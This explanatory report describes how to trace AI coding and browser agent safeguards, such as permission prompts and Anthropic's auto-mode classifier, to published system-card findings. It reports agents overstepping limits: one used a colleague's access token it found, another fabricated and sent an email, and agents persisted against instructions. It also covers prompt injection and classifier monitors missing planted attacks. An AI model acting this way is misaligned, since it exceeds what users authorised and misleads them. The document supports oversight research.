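# Tracing AI agent product controls to system-card findings through public documents

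## What is being traced, and what would count as a causal link?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can run commands, edit files, send messages or operate a browser for a user. Companies that build agents publish system cards, reports that accompany a model and describe its tests, observed behaviour and safeguards. They also ship product controls, which are features or defaults that limit an agent's actions, check them or ask for approval. Tracing a control to a finding means working out, from public documents alone, whether something in a card helped bring about the control.

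One pair of events dates from early 2026. In February, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Opus 4.6 described an agent that a user had asked to open a pull request (a proposed change to shared code) on the code-hosting site GitHub. The agent had no login, and instead of asking for one, it searched an internal system, found an access token that it knew belonged to someone else, and used it. On March 24, Anthropic added a setting called auto mode to its coding agent, in which a second model, called a classifier, approves or blocks actions in the user's place (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists searching for other credentials after a failed login among the actions the classifier should block.

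The check fits the incident and came after it. Anthropic may have built it because of the incident, but it may also have planned the check already, or wanted it for another purpose and found that it covered this case too. The documents needed to distinguish these explanations depend on the exact claim.

### Findings, controls and their records

A propensity finding is a published result about what a model tends to do unprompted. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally distinguishes what a system "tends" to do, its propensity, from what it can do, its capability. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) adds that a model can fail because a tendency distorts its decisions, even when it is able to succeed.

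The Opus 4.6 card contains both sorts of result. Testers found the model much better than its predecessors at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention, but they had explicitly told it to try, so that result concerns capability. In another test, Anthropic altered computer-use tasks so that the intended solution was impossible. When asked to forward an email that was not in the inbox, the model sometimes wrote the email itself, using invented information, and sent it. The model continued to use such workarounds even when standing instructions discouraged them. This is overeager behaviour, which Anthropic's cards also call "overly agentic", in which an agent trying to help takes an action the user did not authorise.

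Capability scores are a poor substitute for findings of this kind. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests agents under pressure to choose unsafe tools, found that general capability was largely unrelated to safety propensity. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) lists three weaknesses of propensity tests: a model may recognise that it is being tested, it may be playing a role that the scenario suggests, and ambiguous instructions may explain an action that looks deliberate. The first two are less of a concern for the GitHub incident because it came from ordinary work inside Anthropic, but a single incident can't show how often such behaviour occurs.

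Controls take several forms. The simplest is the permission prompt, a request that the user approve one action before the agent takes it. Operator, a browser agent that OpenAI released in January 2025, would draft an email and then ask whether to send it. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) also describes a "watch mode" that paused work on sensitive sites when the user stopped watching. A sandbox confines the agent to an isolated environment. Auto-review, a setting in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, sends approval requests to a separate agent instead of the user.

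Companies revise and extend their cards after publication. An addendum is a later or shorter document that applies an existing card to a new model version or product. When OpenAI moved Operator to a newer model, o3, it issued an addendum to the o3 and o4-mini card. OpenAI reran the earlier test of whether the agent asks for confirmation when it should, and reported 94%, compared with 92% for the previous model. Unlike a single card, an addendum like this shows a company measuring the same control twice.

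A changelog is a publisher's own dated list of changes, and a diff shows what changed between two versions of a text. The second page of the Opus 4.6 card is a changelog. Its entry for February 10 records that a commitment about "all future models" above a certain capability now covers "all future frontier models". A diff would show the added word even if Anthropic had not disclosed it, but only the changelog gives the reason, which was to match a commitment in an earlier card. A diff requires two captures, which are dated copies of the page held by an archive, a mirror or the researcher.

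The same body of records includes safety frameworks, which are companies' published policies on which risks they test for and which safeguards they then require. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework.

### Four causal claims

"The finding led to the control" can mean at least four things. Each has its own counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the finding, all else being equal.

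| The finding influenced... | Without the finding... |
|---|---|
| whether the company built the control | the control would not exist |
| how the control works | the control would exist, but it would check different actions or judge them by different rules |
| when it shipped, and to whom | the same control would have reached users on another date, or other users first |
| whether it is on by default | the same control would be available, with a different starting setting |

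Operator shows how the first two differ. Before release, OpenAI ran the model without safeguards on 100 prompts that resembled expected use, such as purchases and email management, and found 13 errors. Users could have reversed eight of them within minutes. The other five were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe, including an email to the wrong recipient and a wrong item in a food order. OpenAI wrote that, with those rates in mind, it set out to reduce the risk from mistakes, primarily through confirmations, which cut that risk by about 90%.

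The same card also describes a policy that ranked actions by severity and by how easily a user could undo them, and that required safeguards for steps such as completing a purchase. OpenAI illustrated the policy with a hypothetical order for the wrong pair of shoes. It did not say whether the policy or the 100-prompt test came first, so the test may not have led to the control, even though the card reads that way. A company whose agent can spend a customer's money would probably have wanted a confirmation step even after 100 perfect runs, so the 13 errors are weak evidence about whether OpenAI would have built confirmations. They could still have influenced which actions require one, since emails and purchases appear both among the errors and in the policy.

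The Operator card is more explicit about timing. OpenAI had asked outside testers to attack the system, but for safety they often used mock websites and email accounts, so they may have missed the worst cases. They still found vulnerabilities that led to further safeguards. "Accordingly", OpenAI wrote, it released Operator first as a research preview to a limited group. The stated reason explains who received the product and how soon, but not the design of any one control.

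Anthropic also released auto mode in stages. It began as a research preview on the Team plan, was due to reach Enterprise and API customers within days, and became generally available on July 10. Caution, server capacity or sales could each explain this schedule. The dates are easy to establish, but they aren't evidence for one reason over another.

The reasons for making a control the default can differ from the reasons for building it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), dated August 7, announced that new sessions on several plans would start in auto mode from August 14. It justified the change with red-teaming, usage data and a study in which 1,053 paid testers caught 13.6% of planted dangerous commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. It cited no system card. A February finding could have helped to get the control built without influencing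 the August decision. Evidence that Anthropic changed the default because of the tester study would therefore not explain why it built the control.

### Observation and publication

The word "finding" is also ambiguous, because it can mean a company's observation of a behaviour or the later publication of that observation. Either event could have effects. Anthropic learned that its agent had used another person's token by observing the behaviour, and outsiders learned of it only because Anthropic published the observation.

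The Opus 4.6 system card lets readers partly reconstruct the order of events. Staff used early versions of the model during late-stage training and reported hundreds of observations. Anthropic developed new test suites to measure overly agentic actions in response to early anecdotes about them. The card also says that prompting can fix some of the increased initiative in coding and that "we have made changes to Claude Code to mitigate this issue". Because those changes were made before the card was published, they could have been a response to the internal observations but not to the published card.

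A link is therefore still possible when a control predates the card. For the observation claim, the relevant date is when the company noticed the behaviour, which public documents usually give vaguely ("late-stage training" is typical) or not at all. For a claim about publication, the natural starting point is the card's release date, because customers, journalists and officials can only press for a change once they have read about the problem.

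Publication of a finding can influence a control that shipped earlier, because a company that expects to publish an awkward result has a reason to prepare a fix it can describe alongside it. From outside, this would look the same as a control prompted by the observation itself. The Operator card, in which the errors and the confirmations appeared together on January 23, 2025, is compatible with either explanation.

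A finding can lead to a product change even if it isn't serious enough to delay a release. Anthropic wrote that none of the increases in misaligned behaviour it saw in Opus 4.6 affected its deployment assessment, but it still changed Claude Code. A researcher who looked only at release decisions would have concluded that the finding had no consequences.

### Tightening and loosening

Operator's confirmations tighten human oversight by having the user decide more often. Auto mode can tighten or loosen oversight, depending on what the user did before. Anthropic called it "a substantial improvement" for people who had switched off permission prompts altogether, and "arguably a regression" for people who approve every action carefully by hand. The first group gains a check it didn't have, while the second replaces its own judgement with a classifier that sometimes errs.

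Many users fall between those two groups because of approval fatigue, the habit of approving prompts without reading them when there are too many. In its account of how it built auto mode, Anthropic reported that users accept 93% of prompts, and in its August announcement it reported 97%. A high acceptance rate does not prove that users aren't reading the prompts, since most requests are probably harmless, as Anthropic concedes in the August announcement. Anthropic's documentation describes each permission mode as a different tradeoff "between convenience and oversight".

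Propensity measurement offers a formal counterpart to this. A capability model treats more ability as better. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* instead annotates responses with an interval from *b_l* to *b_u*, on a scale from −3 to +3, and estimates where a system's propensity *θ* lies. That propensity can fall below or above the interval. Initiative in an agent seems to work the same way, since an agent with too little leaves the work to the user and one with too much uses somebody else's token.

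What a finding could explain depends on whether a control adds or removes oversight. Evidence that agents overstep is an obvious reason to add a check, but a much less obvious reason to remove a human from the decision. Where one feature does both, the finding may explain the check while something else, such as convenience, explains the missing approval prompts. Convenience is then a rival explanation, meaning another cause that could have produced the same control without the finding. Defence against prompt injection is another rival explanation. Instructions hidden in a web page or file can redirect an agent from the user's task, and a company might build the same check to stop that.

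### Why the order of events proves little

Agent products change so often that a matching control follows almost any finding. Anthropic's documentation of permission modes lists more than a dozen versions of Claude Code that changed some detail of permissions, nearly all of them later than the version current in mid-July 2026. One of these, version 2.1.257, made auto mode block an agent from reading credentials that belong to the host machine instead of to its task. Like the March launch, that change came after the February card and concerns credentials. Order and resemblance alone therefore link it to the GitHub incident as strongly as they link the March launch.

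The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. When controls ship every few weeks, one is about as likely to follow a finding whether or not the finding prompted it. The ratio is then close to one, so the sequence is very weak evidence of a causal link. The order of events is more informative when a control shipped before anyone made the observation, because that rules out the observation as its cause.

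### Who needs the answer

Researchers want to know whether published tests lead to product changes or only describe models. If an agent causes fewer incidents after an update, they also need to know whether the model's tendencies changed or a check was added around an unchanged model. That check could be missing when a customer runs the same model in a different product.

The question matters to customers because an administrator deciding whether to accept a new default would like to know if it responds to failures that could occur on the company's own systems. When Anthropic changed the default in August, it kept auto mode opt-in for Enterprise customers to give administrators time to review the change. It still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

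Regulators have begun to expect companies to connect their risk findings to their controls. Measure 1.2 of the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary means of complying with the AI Act, requires signatories to assess systemic risks continuously and take the results into account when they implement mitigations (reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*). Measure 1.3 requires a changelog for every framework update, with a version number, a date and an explanation of how and why the framework changed. These duties concern systemic risks such as cyber offence and loss of control, so an agent that deletes the wrong branch of code may fall outside them. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (CSET, 2025) notes that the Code does require companies to examine a model's propensities as a source of risk. It also regrets that companies need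 to publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only under limited conditions. The EU's AI Office receives the fuller reports, but everyone else has to rely on what companies publish.

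## Which public records exist, and how are earlier versions recovered and dated?

Seven kinds of public record can help show whether a finding led to a control: system cards, addenda, the changelogs inside cards, product documentation, release notes, code repositories (with the packages built from them) and engineering posts. Companies write them for different readers and revise them at different times. A researcher must identify which record could contain the missing fact, then recover the version that was public at the relevant time.

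### What each record can show

| Record | What it can establish | What it usually leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| System card | the company knew of a behaviour by the publication date | which product change followed, and in which version |
| Addendum | how a newer model or product compares with the one in the main card | whatever the company left to the main card |
| Changelog inside a card | old and new wording, the company's date, sometimes a reason | changes the company did not log |
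| Product documentation | what a control does and how users set it | when the text last changed, and why |
| Release notes | the version and day on which a change shipped | the reason |
| Repository or package | the exact files in a release, and when they appeared | the reason, and anything that runs on the company's servers |
| Engineering post | the company's own account of its reasons and tests | when each step happened, and any reasons it left out |

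A system card is usually the best source for a finding but a poor source for the related product control. In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic mentioned changes to Claude Code without naming them or giving a version. It gave more detail on browser safeguards, reporting that prompt injections succeeded in 0.26% of test scenarios with the previous safeguards and 0.77% with the updated ones. Across 389 scenarios, those rates amount to one and three successes, so the difference may be due to chance. Anthropic added that the updated safeguards raised 15 times fewer false alarms in production, which improved "the user experience". It thus gives a control, a measurement and a reason, but says only that the safeguards are in "various products".

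Anthropic's *Changelog* for Claude Code lists release notes with a version number and date for every entry. Nine releases appeared between April 13 and 18, 2026, including two each on the 14th, 15th and 16th, so a version number can identify a release more precisely than a date. Most entries don't include reasons for the changes. In early April, Anthropic fixed a fault in which auto mode did not respect "explicit user boundaries", such as an instruction not to push code. The entry mentions no incident, test or system card, so although the fix sounds like a response to overeager behaviour, it could have come from an ordinary bug report.

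The labels in release notes are also unreliable. The notes for version 2.1.113 have more than 30 entries, three of which begin with "Security". That label is missing from the entries for a new setting that blocks chosen internet domains in the sandbox and for a fix to a bug that let some commands run outside the sandbox without a permission prompt. The notes also skip versions 2.1.88, 2.1.102 through 2.1.104, and 2.1.106. Anthropic may have withdrawn those versions, kept them internal or written no notes for them.

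A repository can contain the instructions a company gives its model. Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about language models, noticed that the standing instructions for GPT-5-Codex in OpenAI's command-line tool were notably shorter than those for other models. He linked to a diff comparing instructions for different models, which doesn't show that OpenAI shortened anything over time.

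Engineering posts come closest to explaining why a product control changed. In its August post on auto mode, Anthropic described a two-week pilot in which Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. Apollo gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had succeeded. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about the code repository it was protecting, and the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The post connects the finding to the change but gives no date or version number for the change, so a researcher would have to look for those in the release notes.

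### How addenda divide the record

An addendum is written for readers who also have the main card. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.1 refers readers to the Claude 4 card, published three months earlier, for methods and threat models. Anthropic ran an "abridged version" of its safeguards tests, in English only, to look for differences from Opus 4. Its safety framework didn't require new tests of dangerous capabilities because Opus 4.1 was not "notably more capable" than the last model that went through the full set, but Anthropic ran some voluntarily.

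A model may still show a behaviour that its addendum doesn't mention. Anthropic wrote that some "concerning edge-case behaviors" of Opus 4 appeared to persist in Opus 4.1, and readers have to open the main Claude 4 card to learn more about them. The reasons for a control can also be split between the two documents. Anthropic kept the same protections against prompt injection for Opus 4.1 because it again found very similar susceptibility, but the earlier results are in the Claude 4 card.

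Scores may also differ between system cards because the evaluations changed. The addendum reports that Opus 4.1 responded harmlessly to 98.76% of prohibited requests and Opus 4 to 97.27%. Anthropic had added policy areas and replaced some prompts since releasing Opus 4, so the addendum's Opus 4 figure may not match the one in Opus 4's own card. In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic similarly notes that it corrected the grading of one prompt-injection benchmark, so the numbers may differ from those in earlier cards.

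OpenAI has split the record of one product, Codex, across several documents. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that monitors company web pages for changes, captured a list of their titles from OpenAI's safety page.

| Codex model | Where OpenAI documented it |
|---|---|
| codex-1 (May 2025) | addendum to the o3 and o4-mini card |
| GPT-5-Codex (September 2025) | addendum to the GPT-5 card |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | its own system card |
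| GPT-5.2-Codex (December 2025) | addendum to the GPT-5.2 card, which is itself titled an update to the GPT-5 card |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | its own system card |

None of these documents is a revision of another, so no changelog connects them, and the meaning of a control can change from one to the next. In May 2025, OpenAI described agents that each ran in a cloud container without internet access. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 system card* (2025), by September the model was also available locally, in the user's terminal or code editor. Isolating an agent on a customer's laptop is a different task from isolating it on a company's server. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card* (2025) again lists sandboxing among the product's safeguards. To follow that control from May to December, a researcher has to read the documents in date order alongside the main cards.

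### Recovering earlier versions

The first step is to list every address where a text has appeared, including the live page, any PDF, any second site and the page that links to them. OpenAI published the first Codex addendum both as a web page and as a PDF. The web page's title includes "OpenAI o3 and o4-mini system card", while the PDF's title, *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025), omits "OpenAI", so a search for either exact title could miss the other copy.

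The researcher next enters each address in a public web archive, such as the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which returns a calendar of dated copies, and saves the nearest copy on each side of the event. Archives tend to visit obscure documentation pages far less often than prominent ones, so a month without captures is no evidence that a page stayed the same or didn't exist. Archived copies can also be incomplete, because many pages load part of their text only after a script runs or a reader clicks a button. An archived copy may also combine text and images collected at different times.

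Public code repositories often keep a full history of each file. Git, the system that most software projects use, stores each edit as a commit with the author, a date and the lines that changed. Anthropic generates its release notes from a file on GitHub, so the commits to that file should show when the company added an entry and whether it reworded the entry later. Commit dates come from the author's computer, whose clock may be wrong, and a project's owner can rewrite the history. A copy of the repository made at the time preserves the history as it was then.

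Package registries, the services from which developers download software, record when each version was uploaded. The registry sets this time, so researchers can use it to check the publisher's own date. They can also download the versions before and after a change, unpack them and compare the files. This became harder for Claude Code on April 17, 2026, when Anthropic switched from JavaScript text to a native program in version 2.1.113, because native programs can't be usefully compared line by line. Packages also omit whatever runs on the company's servers. In its August post, Anthropic described an "API-side" check for prompt injection, which it could presumably change without releasing a new version of Claude Code.

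Documentation is the easiest record to lose because companies edit it in place. Anthropic publishes a plain-text index of its documentation pages, so a researcher can copy all of them on a schedule. Some outsiders already follow the changes. An issue of Claude Code Digest (2026) stamped March 24, 2026, at 20:18:24 describes auto mode, in which Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. The August post gives the same limits, so Anthropic probably didn't change them in between. The digest also mentions a command that prints the classifier's default rules. Saving its output for each new version would produce a dated series of the rules.

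Claude Code Digest is useful for the content and timing of releases but not for the motives behind them. It asserts that "enterprise pushback clearly shaped this release" without citing a source. The claim may be right, but it is no better supported than any other reader's guess.

Anthropic stores revised cards as new PDFs at new addresses, each containing a long string of letters and digits. The older files can stay online after the company stops linking to them, and search engines or other documents may still list their addresses. The Opus 4.6 card links to the Opus 4.5 card through both a short address, which Anthropic can point at whichever revision is current, and the address of a particular file. The file address is more useful to a researcher because it shows which version the company was citing at the time. The same methods recover old versions of safety frameworks.

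### What a line diff reports

A line diff splits the old and new texts into lines and finds the longest series of lines that occurs in both in the same order. It treats the remaining lines of the old text as removed and those of the new text as added. Suppose the old text has the lines A, B, C, D and the new one has A, C, D, B. The longest common series is A, C, D, so the diff marks B as removed from one place and added in another, although its wording is unchanged.

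In the Opus 4.5 card's changelog, Anthropic recorded on December 5, 2025 that it had moved some information about selection criteria from the results to the details in a section on a staff survey. A reader who saw only the removed lines might conclude that the company had withdrawn the information.

PDFs add further false changes because they store a page's layout along with its text. The original Opus 4.6 card had no changelog. When Anthropic inserted one as page 2, every later page number rose by one, which changed nearly every line in the table of contents. The changelog uses the new numbering, so a passage it lists as corrected on page 13 is on page 12 of the original. Some lines also break at different words. In a sentence on excessive refusals, "Claude" ends a line in the original but begins the next line in the March copy, so a line diff marks both lines as changed.

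Software that extracts text from a PDF can introduce errors. In the March copy, it can put invisible characters in place of the spaces around bold or linked phrases, which turns "overall rate" into a single word. It can also turn the quotation mark before a computer command into an accent. A company's own copies of a document can have similar differences. The December 2025 Codex addendum on OpenAI's main site has the same introduction as OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) on its deployment safety site. But the main site uses a non-breaking hyphen in the model's name and the other site uses an ordinary one, so a text comparison program marks every line that contains the name as changed.

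The remedy is to clean both texts in the same way before comparing them word by word. Cleaning involves removing page numbers and invisible characters, using one kind of hyphen and space, and joining broken lines into paragraphs. But it can also hide real changes. For example, a comparison that ignores capital letters would miss that Anthropic standardised the capitalisation of its footnotes on February 6. The researcher should therefore keep the raw files and check any important passage by eye.

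Relying on someone else's summary of a diff is also risky. ConductAtlas summarised a change to OpenAI's safety page as the "removal of several linked system cards and technical reports". The diff shows a "Load more" button in place of the last four titles on the list, including the first Codex addendum and the o3 and o4-mini card, so OpenAI had probably moved them behind the button. ConductAtlas also counted the whole list as one modified sentence, with none added or removed, so its totals did not show how much had changed.

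### Dating a change

A change happened after the last capture without it and no later than the first capture with it. If those captures date from times *a* and *b*, the uncertainty is *b* − *a*. More frequent captures shorten the interval only if they fall close to the change.

The Opus 4.6 card provides an example. On February 17, according to its changelog, Anthropic lowered the model's score on a test called Humanity's Last Exam from 53.1% to 53.0%. A search index dates three copies of the card:

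| Copy indexed on | Latest entry in its changelog |
|---|---|
| February 5, 2026 | no changelog |
| February 11, 2026 | February 10 |
| March 8, 2026 | March 6 |

The February 17 entry is missing from the second copy and present in the third, so it appeared between February 11 and March 8, a 25-day interval. Without the second copy, the interval would be 31 days, from February 5 to March 8. A capture from February 18 that contained the entry would have reduced the interval to seven days.

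Anthropic's date is consistent with the captures, but this is a weak check, because any date in the 25-day interval would have passed. The entries for February 6 and 10 pass a stricter check, because both had to fall within the six days between the first two copies.

The rule also works only if each capture shows the text that was current at the time. A capture of a web page normally does, but a capture of a PDF at a fixed address may not. Someone who downloads the original file in June will still get the February text, even though Anthropic has long since replaced it. The link to the card identifies the current file, so the researcher should also capture the page that contains that link. Gradual releases cause a similar problem, because two users may see different versions of a product on the same day.

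The date a change was first seen is easy to mistake for the date it was made. ConductAtlas wrote that OpenAI's safety page "was updated on September 5, 2026", but it had last captured the page on August 19, so OpenAI could have made the change at any point in those 17 days.

Captures can establish which of two events came first only if their intervals don't overlap. For example, if a new control appeared in the documentation between February 20 and March 3, that interval would lie inside the 25-day interval for the February 17 entry, so the captures alone couldn't show which came first. A release date or a commit might settle the question.

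### The revisions of the Opus 4.6 card

Comparing the original with the March copy tests whether the card's changelog is complete and whether Anthropic revised its findings on overeager behaviour. Two stretches of text matter most: the opening, up to section 1.2.4, and sections 6.1.2 to 6.2.4, which contain those findings. Once the false changes are gone, these remain:

| Place | Original | March copy | Log entry |
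|---|---|---|---|
| Contents, section 2.8 | "OSWorld" | "OSWorld-Verified" | February 6 |
| Section 1.2.3 | "model card" | "system card" | February 6 |
| Section 1.2.3 | "all future models" | "all future frontier models" | February 10 |
| Sections 1.2.3 and 6.1.3 | Anthropic will publish a report on sabotage risk | the same, with a dated link to the report | February 10 |

Every change has a log entry. The passages on overeager behaviour, including the GitHub incident and the invented emails, are worded identically in the two copies. Both copies also have the same mistake in a table caption in the section on reward hacking (using shortcuts that meet a task's literal requirements but not its purpose). The caption compares Opus 4.6 with itself, when the context calls for a comparison with Opus 4.5. Anthropic apparently did not fix the caption, though it corrected benchmark scores elsewhere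 by a tenth of a point.

This supports the changelog's accuracy, but only for the text in a small part of a card that runs to more than 200 pages. Anthropic used a chart to report how often the model overstepped in computer-use tasks, and checking a chart requires images of the page from both versions. Charts can change, since the March 6 entry records a new figure in a chart of scores on BrowseComp, a test of web search. Anthropic had found three more answers that the model reached by unintended means, and it marked them wrong without rerunning the test. It said it had rechecked only the best-scoring single-agent configuration, so other points in the chart may contain similar errors.

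A logged reason can be slightly inaccurate even when the logged change is real. The stated reason for adding "frontier" was to match the Opus 4.5 card, but in that card Anthropic promised risk reports for all future frontier models that "clearly exceed" Opus 4.5's capabilities. The revised sentence has "exceeding", without "clearly", so it also covers models that are only slightly more capable. The difference is small and probably an oversight, but a researcher who relied on the stated reason would have misquoted the original promise.

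The comparison also helps to date a control. The sentence about changes to Claude Code is already in the original, so a feature that first shipped after February 5 can't be one of those changes. With only the March copy, a researcher couldn't rule out that Anthropic had added the sentence as late as March 8. The March copy predates auto mode by 16 days. Anthropic had already added a link to a later document, the sabotage report, so it might also have added one to auto mode, but only a capture from after March 24 could show whether it did.

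### Dates printed on pages

The date at the top of a page is often the date of its first version. The copy of the Opus 4.6 card with March corrections still has "February 2026" on its cover. Anthropic's post on the auto mode default is dated August 7, 2026 but opens with an update from October 22. In the update, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week, and that it had used its findings from Claude Code to strengthen auto mode across all its products. A researcher who relied on the page date would place both statements 76 days too early.

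Anthropic labelled that update, but it may have made other edits without labelling them. The post's headline and later passages include a plan called Ultra, but the sentence that announces the change for August 14 mentions only Pro, Max and Team. Anthropic may have added Ultra afterwards and missed that sentence, or the post may have been inconsistent from the start. A capture from August would probably show which explanation is correct.

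Some dates are wrong. OpenAI's deployment safety site labels the system card for o3 and o4-mini "Published March 1, 2024", but the company released those models in April 2025. Citation software that uses this label would list the card as OpenAI (2024) and date it more than a year before the first Codex addendum, when the actual gap was about a month. The page also has a notice that the system is no longer in production, so OpenAI has edited the page since first publishing it.

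Details inside a text can be better evidence than the date above it. A footnote to the August post lists the versions an outside company tested, Claude Code 2.1.205 and Codex 0.144.5, which the post describes as the latest available on July 17. The same footnote mentions a new version of Auto-review released "last week", which helps date that release only if the reader knows when Anthropic wrote the sentence.

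### What to keep for each capture

A researcher should keep the file with its address, the time of capture, a hash and the diff from the previous capture. The address should be the full URL reached after any redirects, because a short link may later lead to a different file. It also helps to note the page where the link appeared.

The time should include a time zone. ConductAtlas gives its capture times in Coordinated Universal Time, to the minute. The timestamp on Claude Code Digest's March 24 issue has seconds but no zone, so researchers can't use it to order two events that happened within a few hours of each other. If an archive made the copy, the archive's capture time dates the copy, and the researcher's download time belongs in a separate field.

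A hash is a short string that a program calculates from a file's contents. Changing one character in the file produces a different hash, so matching hashes show that two people have the same file. ConductAtlas prints a 64-character hash for each version it compares. A hash doesn't prove when a researcher made a copy unless they published the hash or deposited it with a third party at the time. For PDFs, the hash should come from the original file rather than from extracted text, which varies with the software.

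The researcher should include a note with the diff explaining how they cleaned the texts and which sections they compared. Readers can then repeat the comparison if they doubt a reported change, and they will know which sections they would have to check separately.

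## How can documents show that one thing caused another?

Historians and political scientists often have to explain an event that happened only once, such as a revolution, from the records that survive. Many of them use process tracing, which *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) defines as the systematic examination of diagnostic evidence in light of a researcher's questions and hypotheses. The method suits product controls because a company decides to build each one only once, and nobody can rerun the decision without the system-card finding.

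Collier says that a researcher needs "good snapshots at a series of specific moments" before explaining how one step led to the next. Dated captures of documentation and release notes provide these snapshots. The causal argument then depends on how well each piece of evidence fits the claim compared with other explanations.

### The four tests

Process tracers sort evidence into four tests, based on whether passing is only necessary for a claim, only sufficient, both or neither. Passing is necessary if the claim can't be true without it, and sufficient if it proves the claim.

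The examples below use an invented company. In March, it publishes a system card reporting that its coding agent deleted files outside the folder it was working in. In May, it ships a control that blocks such deletions. The claim is that the company built the control because staff had seen the agent delete those files.

| Test | Necessary? | Sufficient? | Invented example of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
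| Straw in the wind | no | no | the card and the release note both use the phrase "outside the working folder" |
| Hoop | yes | no | staff saw the deletions before anyone began work on the control |
| Smoking gun | no | yes | an internal proposal, written before the work began, gives the deletions as the only reason for the control |
| Doubly decisive | yes | yes | the company requires a signed record of the reason for every control, and the record for this one, released by a court, names only the deletions |

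The proposal and the signed record have similar contents, but only the signed record has to exist. Companies build many controls without a written proposal, so the claim could still hold if nobody found one. The claim would fail if the signed record gave another reason for the control.

According to Collier, passing a straw-in-the-wind test also weakens rival explanations slightly, a hoop test somewhat and a smoking-gun test substantially, while passing a doubly decisive test eliminates them. Few documents can eliminate rivals on their own, but a researcher can sometimes do so by combining several weaker tests.

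Mahoney (2012), in *The Logic of Process Tracing Tests in the Social Sciences*, adds that hoop tests vary in difficulty. A test that only requires the control to have shipped after the finding is easy to pass, so passing it is weak evidence that the finding led to the control. If the claim is that the incident determined what the control blocks, the control has to block the command the agent ran. Passing that test is stronger evidence if few comparable controls block the same command.

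Failing a smoking-gun test can also weaken a causal claim. If a company's release notes usually link safety fixes to incident reports, a missing link counts against the claim. A missing link matters much less for a product like Claude Code, whose release notes seldom give reasons.

Mahoney also describes how to test a causal chain through an intermediate step. If the finding was necessary for that step, and the step was necessary for the control, then the finding was necessary for the control. Suppose the invented company's engineers turned the deletions into an automated test, then used its results to write the control's rules. Public records might document both links even if no single document connects the deletions to the control. Anthropic's tests of overly agentic actions in Opus 4.6 could be the intermediate step in such a chain, but a researcher would still need evidence that the tests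 influenced a control.

### Writing down predictions before the search

Ricks and Liu (2018), in *Process-Tracing Research Designs*, present the procedure as a checklist of seven steps:

1. Write down the hypothesis and its rivals.
2. Make a timeline that starts when the proposed cause first appears and ends at or just after the outcome.
3. Draw a graph of the steps that connect them.
4. Identify what could have happened differently at each step.
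5. Work out what the outcome would then have been.
6. Look for evidence about the main hypothesis.
7. Do the same for each rival.

The first five steps come before any data collection and can show that there is nothing to trace. For example, if a law already required the company to build the control, the finding could hardly have influenced whether it did.

For the invented company, a list of predictions might look like this:

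| Record | The deletions prompted the control | The company had already planned it | The company built it against prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository history | work begins after staff saw the deletions | work begins earlier | work could begin at any time |
| The control's rules | cover mistakes made during ordinary tasks | follow the earlier plan | focus on actions taken after the agent reads outside content |
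| Test files | recreate the deletions | recreate them only in later additions, if at all | contain hidden instructions |
| Engineering post | discusses the agent's own errors | mentions the earlier plan | discusses attackers |

A researcher who hasn't fixed these predictions in advance can make almost any record fit. A new password check might look like a response to deleted files because both involve permissions. Someone who searches 40 release notes for anything similar to a finding will probably see a match. Choosing the records, the date range and the definition of a match beforehand makes this harder. It also makes failed predictions visible, since the researcher has to report them along with the successful ones. Publishing a hash of the list before the search lets others check that the list came first.

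This precaution helps because researchers estimate by judgement how surprising a record would be, and that is difficult once they have read it. In principle, the order of analysis doesn't matter. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, point out that the same evidence has to support the same conclusion in whatever order a researcher analyses it. Researchers can still use evidence they didn't expect. If it suggests a new explanation, Fairfield and Charman advise adding that explanation to the list and starting the analysis again.

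### Updating the odds

Fairfield and Charman prefer to weigh evidence with Bayes' rule instead of sorting it into tests. In its odds form, the rule is:

**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

The odds on a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false. Prior odds are the odds before the researcher considers a piece of evidence, and posterior odds are the odds afterwards.

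The numbers here are invented. A researcher gives a prior probability of 0.30 to the claim that a system-card finding led a company to build a control. They then find a post in which the company cites the finding as its reason. They judge that the company would publish such a post with probability 0.5 if the claim were true and 0.05 if it were false. Later they find proof that the company was building the control before it knew of the behaviour described in the finding. They give that evidence a probability of 0.05 if the claim is true and 0.5 if it is false.

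| Evidence | Probability if true | Probability if false | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| Stated citation | 0.5 | 0.05 | 10 | 4.3 | 0.81 |
| Proof of an earlier start | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.30 |

The two pieces of evidence cancel out because one multiplies the odds by ten and the other divides them by ten. If the dates were certain, the proof would have zero probability under the claim, since a cause can't come after its effect. The 0.05 allows for errors in the dates. For example, staff may have noticed the behaviour earlier than the public records suggest.

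The early start is mainly evidence about whether the company would have built the control without the finding. Engineers could still have revised the control's rules after the finding, so the claim that the finding changed the rules needs a separate calculation.

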